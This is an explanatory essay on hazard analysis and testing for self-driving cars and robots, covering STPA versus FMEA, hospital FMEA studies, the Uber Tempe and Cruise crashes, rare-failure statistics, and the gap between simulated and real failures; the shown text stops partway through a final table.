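Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to cover accidents in which every component works. It treats safety as a control problem, in which a controller gives commands, something else carries them out, and the controller relies on feedback to know what is happening. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists what the method is meant to catch, including flawed assumptions, missing design requirements, human confusion and interactions between systems. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives guidance for using it on real projects. STPA has four steps, which the delivery robot can illustrate.

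The team first defines the purpose of the analysis. It names the losses it wants to prevent, such as an injury to a pedestrian or motorist, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a robot standing in the road when the traffic has a green light. The team also decides what counts as part of the system. Suppose the system includes the supervisor, who watches several robots on a screen, and the manager who sets the supervisor's workload.

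It then draws the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between the people and machines involved. The robot's software commands the wheels and receives camera images. The supervisor can tell the robot to go or wait, and sees its video. The manager decides how many robots each supervisor watches, and sees monthly figures for late deliveries. The diagram already shows that the manager has no way of knowing how long a robot waits for an answer.

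Next, the team goes through each command and asks how it could be unsafe. Sulaman and colleagues give four possibilities, and for the command to drive across the road they might produce the following:

| How the command can be unsafe | At the crossing |
|---|---|
| The robot needs it and doesn't get it | The robot has paused halfway across and nothing tells it to carry on |
| It comes when it is dangerous | The robot sets off while cars are moving |
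| It comes too early or too late | The robot sets off in the last two seconds of the green signal |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The robot stops before it reaches the far kerb |

Finally, the team works out how each of these could happen. For example, the robot might stop before the far kerb because its designers programmed it to stop and call the supervisor whenever it cannot identify something in front of it. That rule is sensible on a pavement, but a child's balloon could drift into the robot's path when it is halfway across the road. The robot would stop and call, and if the supervisor was busy with three other robots and took 40 seconds to answer, the signal would have changed by then.

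The camera, the motors and the radio all worked, and the supervisor did nothing wrong. An FMEA has no obvious row for this accident because no component failed, although an alert team might think of it anyway. The missing requirement is that the robot must not wait for help in the road, and the manager's staffing was part of the cause. A simulator in which the supervisor answers every call at once would never produce the accident, however good its search algorithm. If somebody added the delay to the simulator, a search could find how long a delay would put the robot in danger.

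The last step depends heavily on imagination. Sulaman and colleagues rated finding the causes as hard, partly because there were so many. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure to help newcomers who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps. So even people who teach the method don't assume it finds everything. STPA also has no step for ranking its findings, which avoids the faulty arithmetic but leaves the team with a long list and no guidance on where to start.

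### How much two analyses agree

Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and FMEA to the same forward collision avoidance system, which warns a driver about an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher had already done the STPA. Another did the FMEA from the same documents without seeing the STPA results.

STPA identified 22 hazards and FMEA 21, for a total of 30 different hazards. The researchers report that both methods found 13 of these, only STPA found another nine, and only FMEA found the other eight. In their list of matches, however, two STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards, so the 13 shared FMEA hazards match only 11 from STPA, and FMEA missed 11 STPA hazards rather than nine. On either count, each method missed more than a quarter of the total.

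STPA did slightly better on interactions between components, as we would expect if Leveson's argument is right. Two of the hazards that only STPA found, about 18%, involved such interactions. FMEA also found some interaction hazards, but none that STPA had missed. The clearer difference was that STPA gave more detailed causes, including messages that arrive late. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA, in that case over functional hazard analysis, which examines what could go wrong with each of a system's functions.

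Sulaman and colleagues classed none of the hazards found by either method as human error. They suggest this is because the system involves little human input. This isn't very convincing, since the system first warns the driver and then waits for a reaction.

The larger problem is that only one person used each method, so the differences could come from the people rather than the methods. A hospital experiment suggests that who does the analysis matters a great deal. In 2009, Shebl and colleagues recruited two teams of staff from two teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust. Both used FMEA to examine how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams described the process in the same main steps, and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists.

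The teams found 83 different failures, and both teams found about a fifth of them. The usual figure for this overlap is 17%, which is lower because it divides by all 100 entries and so counts the shared failures twice. A hospital that had relied on one team would have missed two-thirds of what the other found. The teams also scored the failures very differently and so would have worked on different problems first. They used the same method but agreed less than the two analysts of the collision system, who used different ones. The comparison of FMEA with STPA therefore can't show how much the choice of method matters.

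The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in a second. The same calculation gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures in total, of which the two teams together found 56%. It assumes that every failure was equally easy to think of. Both teams probably thought of the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. But if the teams described the same failure in different ways and nobody matched the descriptions, the estimate is too high.

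Shebl and colleagues also tested the analysis more directly, by comparing it with the trust's incident reports on the two drugs from January 2006 to January 2009. Of the 22 reports that fell within its scope, 13 (59%) involved a type of failure the teams had listed. Of the nine they had missed, seven were doses that patients never received and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. Missed doses were the most common failure in the reports.

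Twenty-two incidents is a small sample, and hospital staff do not report everything that goes wrong. But the teams did not need to predict these failures, because the incidents had already happened in their own trust. A search of its database would have turned up the missed doses. The teams' scores did not match the reports well either. They expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams also gave most failures a severity of 5 to 7 out of 10, but the reported incidents had caused minor harm or none. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have imagined the worst outcome. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a sample of 22 incidents could easily miss a rare death.

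### From a list of failures to less harm

A list that matches the incident reports would not show that patients came to less harm. *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much* (Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber, 2012) questions whether FMEA, which is widely used, has as much evidence behind it as people might assume.

*Evaluating the application of failure mode and effects analysis technique*, a systematic review of the method's use on hospital wards, describes a project in a neonatal intensive care unit. The researchers completed every step of the analysis and concluded that the most harmful recurring risks came from the way staff dealt with one another, especially when they transferred patients. They proposed a structured way of passing on information but did not report what effect the analysis had, so we can't tell from their study whether the babies were any safer.

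Another project in the review aimed to reduce infections in children who receive nutrition through a tube into a central vein. Its effect is easier to measure because a hospital can compare the number of infections per day of tube use before and after the change. A fall in infections would still be weak evidence without a comparison ward. Hospitals tend to change several things at once, and a ward that starts a safety project after an unusually bad year will probably have fewer infections the next year whatever it does. A lower risk priority number is even weaker evidence, because the team that made the changes also chooses the new scores.

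### The death in Tempe

Supporters of hazard analysis can point to a case in which the failures ran from the software up to the management. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

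| Seconds before impact | What the software made of her |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle, then alternately an unknown object and a vehicle, either still or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 1.5 | A bicycle, first still and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane, which the car planned to steer around |
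| 1.2 | A bicycle directly in the car's path |

The car detected the pedestrian in plenty of time but never correctly predicted her path. The designers had not programmed the software to allow for a pedestrian intending to cross the road away from a crossing. The software could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it kept changing its classification and discarded her earlier positions each time.

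Once the software recognised the emergency, it held off braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to avoid violent braking at false alarms, and it gave the software time to check the danger and the human operator time to act. The software did not alert the operator when that second began. If a crash was unavoidable by the end of the delay, the car would sound an alert and slow down gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

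The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a lack of adequate measures against complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. It attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture.

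Uber had removed several safeguards. It had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the radars might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The division had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reported that NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions".

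This hazard was easy to foresee. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators routinely met people crossing the road away from crossings. The company even trained operators to look out for such pedestrians, using motorized dummies on a closed course, but its software had no way to anticipate them.

A simulator could have exposed the software fault, but only if someone had included a person with a bicycle in the middle of the road. After the crash, Uber recreated the scene with software from September 2018, and the simulated car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber was testing its own repair on a crash it already knew about, but the test does show that the simulator could represent the situation.

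The risk that an operator would watch a television programme is harder to find by simulating traffic, because such a simulation would not normally include a bored operator. Analysts using STPA who treated the operator as one of the car's controllers would have had to consider what happens if she doesn't brake. They would also have found that the car gave her no warning during the one-second delay. It is less certain that Uber's managers would have acted on these findings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. It moved to a single operator per car during the same period.

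### False assurance

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, argue that safety work can reassure people without justification. They call this "probative blindness" and find it both in past accidents and in everyday safety practice. It is a serious objection to the methods described here, because a finished FMEA looks much the same whether the team thought hard or copied an old one. A manager who hears that the team examined 200 failure modes still doesn't know what it missed.

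The paperwork can even hide a hazard. If Uber had drawn up an FMEA, somebody might well have given the hazard of hitting a pedestrian a reassuring detection score because an operator was supposed to be watching the road. The table would then have listed the operator as a safeguard, even though the operator was watching television.

Supporters can reply that skipping the analysis does not protect against false confidence. Uber had no formal safety plan and was presumably confident enough when it removed the second operator. A written analysis at least records the assumption that the operator will be watching, so a sceptical colleague can challenge it or check it against the recordings. This answers the objection only if somebody does check and has the authority to stop the tests.

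Developers can make the analysis less dependent on what one group happens to think of. Shebl and colleagues advise teams to draw on more than their own experience, and advise hospitals not to set priorities by FMEA alone. A developer can also pay for a second team. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021) had two independent teams of pharmacists spend two months analysing how a Sri Lankan teaching hospital dispenses medicines. A second team helps, but it can miss the same failures as the first. Merging the two English teams' lists would have produced 83 failures instead of 50, but the merged list would still have left out missed doses.

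## The case that many failures cannot be listed in advance

The hospital teams missed a failure that was already in their own trust's records. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, worries more about failures nobody has recorded. He argues that public roads produce a huge number of situations, each so rare that a developer will probably not meet it before release and may never think of it. He wants developers to test vehicles and analyse hazards, but he thinks safety depends just as much on releasing the vehicles cautiously, watching for surprises and responding quickly.

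Engineers call these situations edge cases. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) defines an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific attention from the designers. A rare combination of ice, low sun and heavy traffic isn't an edge case if the car copes without special design work. Koopman's more recent *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* uses the term for anything under-represented in a system's training data, however common it is in the world. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had not included rain or construction zones.

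Ordinary things can also combine in ways that change what a car should do. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. The car should stop for the pedestrian and drive on once they have crossed, but it should wait for the worker to turn the sign round. Any decent set of training data will include people, poles and stop signs, but the software may still not have learned to tell these two cases apart.

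### Two taxis with the same failure rate

To illustrate the difficulty with rare failures, suppose two driverless taxis, A and B, each drive 10 million test miles. All the figures are invented.

| | Taxi A | Taxi B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of failure modes | 10 | 1,000 |
| How often each one occurs | Once per million miles | Once per 100 million miles |
| Total failure rate | One per 100,000 miles | One per 100,000 miles |
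| Failures during the test | About 100 | About 100 |
| Failure modes that appear | Almost certainly all 10 | About 95 |
| Failure rate after perfect repairs | Close to zero | One per 110,000 miles |

If failures occur independently, the chance that a failure mode has appeared at least once is:

> chance of appearing = 1 − e^(−miles driven × failures per mile)

This is 1 − e^−10, or 99.995%, for each of taxi A's failure modes and 1 − e^−0.1, or about 9.5%, for each of taxi B's. Taxi B's engineers see as many failures and do as much repair work as taxi A's, but nearly every failure they see is new, and about 905 failure modes remain. Halving taxi B's failure rate would take about 69 million miles, even if engineers repaired every failure mode perfectly the first time it appeared.

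Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares a more extreme pair of cases, one with 100 kinds of surprise and the other with 100,000. After a billion test miles, the developer in the second case has seen only 1% of the kinds, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

A simulator can drive billions of miles cheaply, but it can't test a car in rare situations that it doesn't include. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine a developer who simulates 10 billion miles using data from 100 million miles of real driving. An event that happens on average once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of never appearing in that data, and if it is missing, replaying the data a hundred times will not add it.

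The calculation does not show that real driving resembles taxi B. Koopman's slide on the subject has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", the term for when rare events together make up a large share of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), his summary of the original argument, claims only that such a distribution could prevent a developer from reaching acceptable safety by driving and fixing failures as they occur.

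How much each repair covers also matters. If 300 of taxi B's failure modes involve different unfamiliar objects in the road, teaching the taxi to slow down for anything it doesn't recognise might deal with most of them at once. Taxi B would then be much closer to taxi A than it appears in the table. A general rule like this helps less with the worker's stop sign, because the software recognises everything in the scene. Koopman also warns that retraining sometimes fails to fix even the problem it was meant to fix.

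Rare events may also affect many vehicles at once. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that every vehicle in a fleet has the same software defects, and that a flood or Halloween costumes can expose many of them to the same situation. A developer who plans to fix each fault after it first appears may find that 50 cars have already encountered it that night.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

A developer can get some idea of whether its system is more like taxi A or taxi B. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses a record of past failures to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind:

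> chance that the next failure is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total failures seen

This works because we can remove any failure from the record and treat it as the next one to happen. It would be a surprise only if no other failure of its kind remained, which means its kind was seen exactly once. The fraction is therefore the share of recorded failures that would have been surprises.

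Suppose a fleet has recorded 40 failures. Twenty happened at roadworks, 12 involved emergency vehicles, and the other eight were all different. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 8/40, or 20%. If the fleet fails once every 100,000 miles, it should have a new kind of failure about once every 500,000 miles. Even after perfect repairs to everything on the list, the fleet would still fail about once every 500,000 miles.

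The method distinguishes the two invented taxis. Taxi A's engineers have seen each failure mode about ten times and none just once, so their estimate is close to zero. In 100 failures, Taxi B's engineers have seen about 90 failure modes exactly once, so their estimate is about 90%, which is almost exactly right.

Real records don't fully meet the estimate's assumptions that past and future failures are independent and come from the same unchanging mixture. Koopman has argued, in a mailing-list discussion of RAND's calculation, that both the software and the roads change. Koopman (2025) writes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that each software update and each change in the surroundings might invalidate previous experience. If a storm adds 20 flood failures to the fleet's record in one night, the estimate falls from 20% to 13% or less, although the engineers have learned almost nothing about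 other dangers.

The estimate also depends on how people sort the failures. An engineer who groups hail, fog and floods as "bad weather" will count fewer kinds of failure that appear only once, and so get a more reassuring estimate. The estimate also does not account for severity, so a new kind of failure that blocks a junction counts the same as one that kills someone.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) notes that people have seldom connected this branch of statistics with the risk of deploying machine-learning systems. It extends the idea from situations a system has never encountered to those it has encountered too rarely to handle reliably. This could help developers decide when a system should decline to act.

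### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her 20 feet down the street. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise (2024) released a report that it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two into a single timeline:

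| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.9 before | The pedestrian stepped onto the crossing against the signal. The robotaxi was moving at about 5.5 miles an hour |
| 5.3 before | She left the robotaxi's lane. It had sped up to about 13.5 miles an hour because its software predicted that she would be out of the way |
| 4.7 before | Oncoming traffic blocked her path and she stopped in the next lane, in front of a Nissan with a human driver |
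| 2.9 before | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles an hour |
| 0.78 before | She landed in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0.25 before | The robotaxi's software sent commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour |
| 1.78 after | It stopped with her underneath |
| 1.83 after | It began to pull over, dragging her with it |
| 8.8 after | It came to rest with a rear tyre on her legs |

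The software tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan and predicted that their paths would cross, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. It lost track of the pedestrian after the Nissan hit her. It then treated the unidentified object in its lane as a possible person and braked hard, but too late.

The dragging followed from a different mistake. The software classified the collision as a side impact, although the pedestrian had gone under the front of the car. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay put after a frontal impact, but to move to the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map kept the software from registering this. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and the software detected them briefly without identifying them. The car stopped because one of its wheels was slipping against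 her body.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without checking what had happened. It also suggested that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to accept, because Exponent itself calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have been just early enough, and the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that.

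Readers can't fully check that conclusion. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the published analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible. He also criticises the car for accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crossing when California law required it to slow down. Slowing down would have given it more time when she reappeared.

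#### Whether a test could have included it

According to the investigation, as reported in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024), Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman disagrees, because cars do hit pedestrians and throw them into other lanes.

A search algorithm would have had trouble finding the whole sequence. The one in Koren and colleagues' simulated crossing, for example, could not make another car throw someone into the road. A simulator would also have had to model how a body lands, what the cameras record when a person is under the car, and how the wheels behave, and its developers would have had to decide that all this was worth building.

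The engineers could have exposed the dragging with a much simpler test, by asking what the car would do if it had just hit a person who was now underneath it, regardless of how the person got there. An analyst using STPA would ask when the command to pull over might be dangerous, and a person under the car is a fairly obvious answer. So the engineers could have predicted the situation in which the car did some of its worst harm, even though the exact sequence of events that led to it was very hard to predict.

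The accident therefore only partly supports Koopman's position, and he does not present it as proof that nobody could have known. He says the training data probably had no examples of a person trapped under the car, but that ordinary hazard analysis should have dealt with such risks. The investigators did not examine Cruise's safety processes, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its engineers failed to list this risk or listed it and accepted it.

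### Watching for surprises

Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had already started moving again, only a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman suggests that a car should not move after an injury crash until a person has checked the scene or a remote operator has stepped in very quickly. This rule would probably have prevented the dragging even if nobody had foreseen the Nissan, the map error or the side-impact mistake.

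A car that waits after every bump may hold up an ambulance, so developers who use stop rules need enough remote staff to answer promptly. City officials and emergency services had complained for months about robotaxis blocking roads, and Koopman thinks these complaints may be why Cruise programmed its cars to pull over so quickly.

Koopman also recommends stopping the whole fleet after a severe accident while engineers find the cause. Cruise kept operating, and its chief executive called the accident an "extremely rare event". California suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days later, largely because officials believed that Cruise had not told them about the dragging. *Cruise Llc* records that the company filed a safety recall for 950 vehicles in November, stating that they might improperly try to pull over after a crash.

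Koopman and Wagner propose safety performance indicators to catch problems before an accident. These are measurements from real use that test the claims in a developer's safety case, the written argument that its system is safe enough. For example, a developer might claim that its car avoids pedestrians because it reliably detects them. The developer could count how often the software loses track of a pedestrian who is still in view, and set a limit of, say, once per 50,000 miles. If the fleet exceeded the limit, the developer would have to re-examine the claim even if nobody had been hurt.

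*In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, a report from the British transport research organisation TRL, also argues that regulators need early warning signs as well as crash statistics.

Engineers could find taxi B's failure modes sooner by studying near misses. Suppose each of its 1,000 failure modes produces 100 near misses for every failure. Each mode would then produce a near miss about once per million miles, so almost all of them would show up within 10 million miles, compared with 9.5% if the engineers waited for failures. But the engineers would have about 10,000 near misses to sort through, and some dangerous failure modes may not produce any.

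A developer also needs a way to judge the rare accidents it expects. Koopman gives the example of a safety case that allows for one incident in 100 million, based on how much the fleet operates. One incident does not necessarily disprove the claim, so the developer has to look at the fleet's whole history.

Cruise described its accident as the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. If the company had allowed for one injury this severe per 100 million miles, the chance of seeing one in the first five million would have been only about 5%. Seeing one that early would have been a good reason to stop and investigate, though not proof that the true rate was higher than allowed.

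The indicators are part of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that Koopman originated. UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard does not define pass or fail criteria or set an acceptable level of risk. A developer could therefore set loose limits and stay within them. Monitoring is useful only if the limits are strict enough to force someone to act, and outsiders can't judge that without seeing the limits.

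Narrower operating limits reduce the number of surprises. A taxi that stays off fast roads and stops working in heavy rain will meet fewer kinds of failure, but it has to detect when the rain is too heavy. Koopman sees the same difficulty with remote assistants, whom he considers essential for robotaxis outside very restricted conditions. The car must detect when it needs help, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. A power cut could also lead to hundreds of cars requesting help at once.

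He would also have liked Cruise to keep a safety driver in each car. The death in Tempe shows that this works only if somebody makes sure the driver is watching.

One objection to relying on surprises is that people are exposed to the first one. Monitoring could have prevented a second dragging in San Francisco, but it would have prevented the first only if earlier warnings had pointed to the fault. Koopman and Wagner partly accept this objection. They want developers to have good reason to expect acceptable safety before release, and they reject setting low standards at first on the promise of later updates. But they think testing cannot provide high confidence in advance, so some uncertainty has to remain when the public starts using the cars.

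### Generated scenarios as a reply

Developers can also look for dangers that nobody has identified. ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, requires this, according to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023). Developers must test known dangerous scenarios, search for unknown ones, evaluate the remaining risk and keep looking after release. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, still think that industry standards put too much emphasis on specifically identified hazards for vehicles that operate in an open world without a human driver.

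Supporters of simulation can reply that scenarios don't have to come from the developer's own records. Engineers can alter recorded drives, and a generative simulator such as Waymo's can create situations that were never recorded. This works well for one part of the problem, ordinary things in unusual combinations. A generator could produce thousands of scenes of people holding, leaning on or carrying stop signs, without anyone having to drive 100 million miles to find each one.

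Koopman accepts that generative AI might help with some of these combinations, but he bets that it won't be enough, because it too depends on the statistics of its training data. An engineer would also still have to think to ask for a scene with a person trapped under a car. If the generator produces scenes at random instead, someone needs to know what the car should do in each one.

A developer could test the reply by freezing a generator and its catalogue of scenarios on a particular date, then recording every new kind of failure that occurs in the fleet afterwards. If there were 50, and 35 matched a generated scenario in which the software had failed for the same reason, the catalogue would have covered 70% of them.

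A large enough catalogue of generated scenarios will match many failures by luck, so the developer should compare it with a catalogue of the same size that uses only recorded drives. The people judging the matches should not know which catalogue a scenario came from. If the generated catalogue did much better, particularly on the severe failures, it would be hard to argue that such failures cannot be anticipated. Waymo's announcement of its generated worlds does not include such a comparison.

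Testing against past accidents would be quicker. A developer could train a generator only on data from before October 2023 and see whether it produces a scenario with a person under a stopped car. The engineers would have to avoid steering it towards that scenario, which may be difficult now that the Cruise accident is well known in the industry.

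## Whether simulated failures match real ones

Suppose a generator produced a scene with a person trapped under a stopped taxi, and the simulated taxi drove on. Before changing anything, the engineers would want to know whether the real taxi would do the same. It might not, because the simulated body, wheels and cameras only approximate the real ones. Engineers call the differences between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap.

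### False alarms and missed failures

A false alarm is a failure that happens in simulation but not in reality. A missed failure happens in reality but not in simulation. Suppose a developer could try the same 1,000 situations both ways, with these invented results:

| | Real taxi fails | Real taxi is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated taxi fails | 45 (true alarms) | 5 (false alarms) |
| Simulated taxi is safe | 155 (missed failures) | 795 (agreed safe) |

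Two measures summarise the table:

> precision = true alarms / all simulated failures = 45 / 50 = 90%
>
> coverage of real failures = true alarms / all real failures = 45 / 200 = 22.5%

Precision uses only the top row and coverage only the left column. If the real taxi had failed in another 500 of the situations where the simulated taxi was safe, precision would still be 90%, but coverage would drop to about 6%. A useless simulator in which the taxi always crashes would have 100% coverage and 20% precision. So a developer that reports that 90% of its simulated failures are real has not shown how many real failures the simulator missed.

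Precision also takes fewer tests to measure, because the developer only has to repeat the 50 simulated failures with the real taxi. To measure coverage, it also has to test situations that looked safe in simulation, and most of those will turn out to be safe.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that false alarms send engineers after faults in the simulator instead of the car, while missed failures create false confidence. A false alarm can also lead to a harmful repair, if engineers make the car brake for something it already handled safely.

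### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison between simulation and a full-sized car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They built a digital copy of a test site in Concord, California, from laser scans and photographs. They then ran Apollo, an open-source driving program, in both the simulator and a real Lincoln.

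The study used one scenario, in which the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then carries on. Three things could vary: how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the car. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre, so an unsafe run could range from a collision to a fairly close pass.

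About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The researchers chose seven cases to repeat on the track, using a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe by a wide margin | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 track runs of cases that were safe in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were also safe.

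Simulation was clearly useful for choosing track tests, but the percentages are very uncertain. If the runs were independent, five out of eight is compatible with a true precision between about 25% and 90%. The 62.5% is also a share of runs rather than cases. Both cases that were unsafe in simulation went wrong on the track at least twice in four attempts, so a developer who repeated each test would have confirmed both.

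Real tests vary a lot too. In one case that was safe in simulation, the smallest distance between the car and the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. In another, it was 5.85 metres in the simulator and 1.94 metres on the first track run, which was a near miss. Part of this variation came from the test equipment. The platform couldn't start automatically at the right moment, so somebody began a countdown when the car moved off and then started the dummy by hand.

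Fremont and colleagues traced most of the unsafe track runs to planning, with Apollo switching between giving way to the pedestrian and going ahead. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Both diagnoses came from the track data, so a match between simulation and track means only that both runs were unsafe. The software may have made a different mistake in each, which matters to an engineer who plans a repair from the simulated run.

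Such comparisons are rare because they take a lot of work. In this experiment, eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half a day for about 25 runs.

### Sixty noise patterns on a small rover

In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) compared many more failures by using a much simpler machine, a small wheeled rover that follows a track marked with coloured tape. A neural network turns each image from the rover's front camera into a speed and a rate of turn. The researchers searched for patterns of visual noise that would make the rover leave the track. Each pattern has up to ten small circular patches that together cover less than 10% of the image.

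The search produced 600 patterns, and the researchers chose 60 to try on the real rover. Thirty had made the simulated rover leave the track, and these included the quickest failures, the slowest and some in between. The other 30 had done no harm in simulation, and ranged from patterns that altered few pixels to patterns that altered many. The researchers drove the real rover once with each pattern. They had run each pattern twice in the simulator, because its results vary, and they compared both simulator runs with the real one. This gave 120 comparisons:

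| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 |

Precision was 58/61, or 0.95, and coverage was 58/86, or 0.67. Sohail and colleagues describe the 28 missed failures as 28 perturbations, their term for the noise patterns. But the table counts simulator runs, and each pattern had two, so the simulator missed between 14 and 28 different patterns at least once.

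The precision is impressive, but less so than it looks, because the real rover left the track with 43 of the 60 patterns. Picking patterns at random would have given a precision of about 72%. The simulator was much worse at showing that a pattern was harmless. Of the 59 simulator runs that ended safely, 28 (47%) used a pattern that made the real rover fail. Sohail and colleagues conclude that simulation is good for deciding what to try on the real machine, but a safe result in simulation does not prove the machine is safe.

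They also checked whether patterns that caused quick failures in simulation did so in reality. The correlation between simulated and real failure times was 0.617, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Squaring that shows that the simulated times account for about 38% of the variation in the real ones. A developer could use the simulated times to rank tests roughly, but many patterns would be out of place.

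The researchers report this result for 27 patterns, but their p-value, 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, fits a calculation with 58 pairs of runs. Those pairs are not independent, because two simulator runs of the same pattern are paired with the same real run. With 27 independent pairs, the p-value would be about 0.0006, which is still strong evidence that the times are related.

A more serious problem is that the two tracks had different shapes. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, and the real one was a U-shaped loop with tighter turns. Sohail and colleagues changed the shape deliberately, to see whether the results would hold on another layout, and they use the difference to explain why the real rover failed sooner. It could also explain many of the missed failures. A pattern that makes the rover drift slightly may do no harm on a long straight but push it over the tape on a tight bend.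 A harder real test raises precision, because some false alarms become correct predictions. It also tends to lower coverage, because the real rover fails in some cases that would otherwise have been safe in both tests. The experiment can't separate these effects from faults in the simulator.

### How the choice of tests changes the score

In both experiments, the researchers tested far from random selections, and this affects coverage in particular. Coverage depends on three quantities:

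> coverage = s × p / (s × p + (1 − s) × m)

Here s is the share of cases that fail in simulation, p is precision, and m is the share of simulated passes that fail in reality. A researcher sets s by choosing how many simulated failures and simulated passes to repeat in reality. Sohail and colleagues chose equal numbers. If they had repeated 50 failures and 10 passes, their coverage would have been higher with the same rover and simulator.

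The formula also gives a rough estimate of what coverage would have been if the researchers had repeated every case they simulated:

| | Track experiment | Rover experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (p) | 62.5% | 95% |
| Simulated passes that failed in reality (m) | 1 of 15 | 28 of 59 |
| Simulated failures among the cases repeated (s) | 8 of 23 | 61 of 120 |
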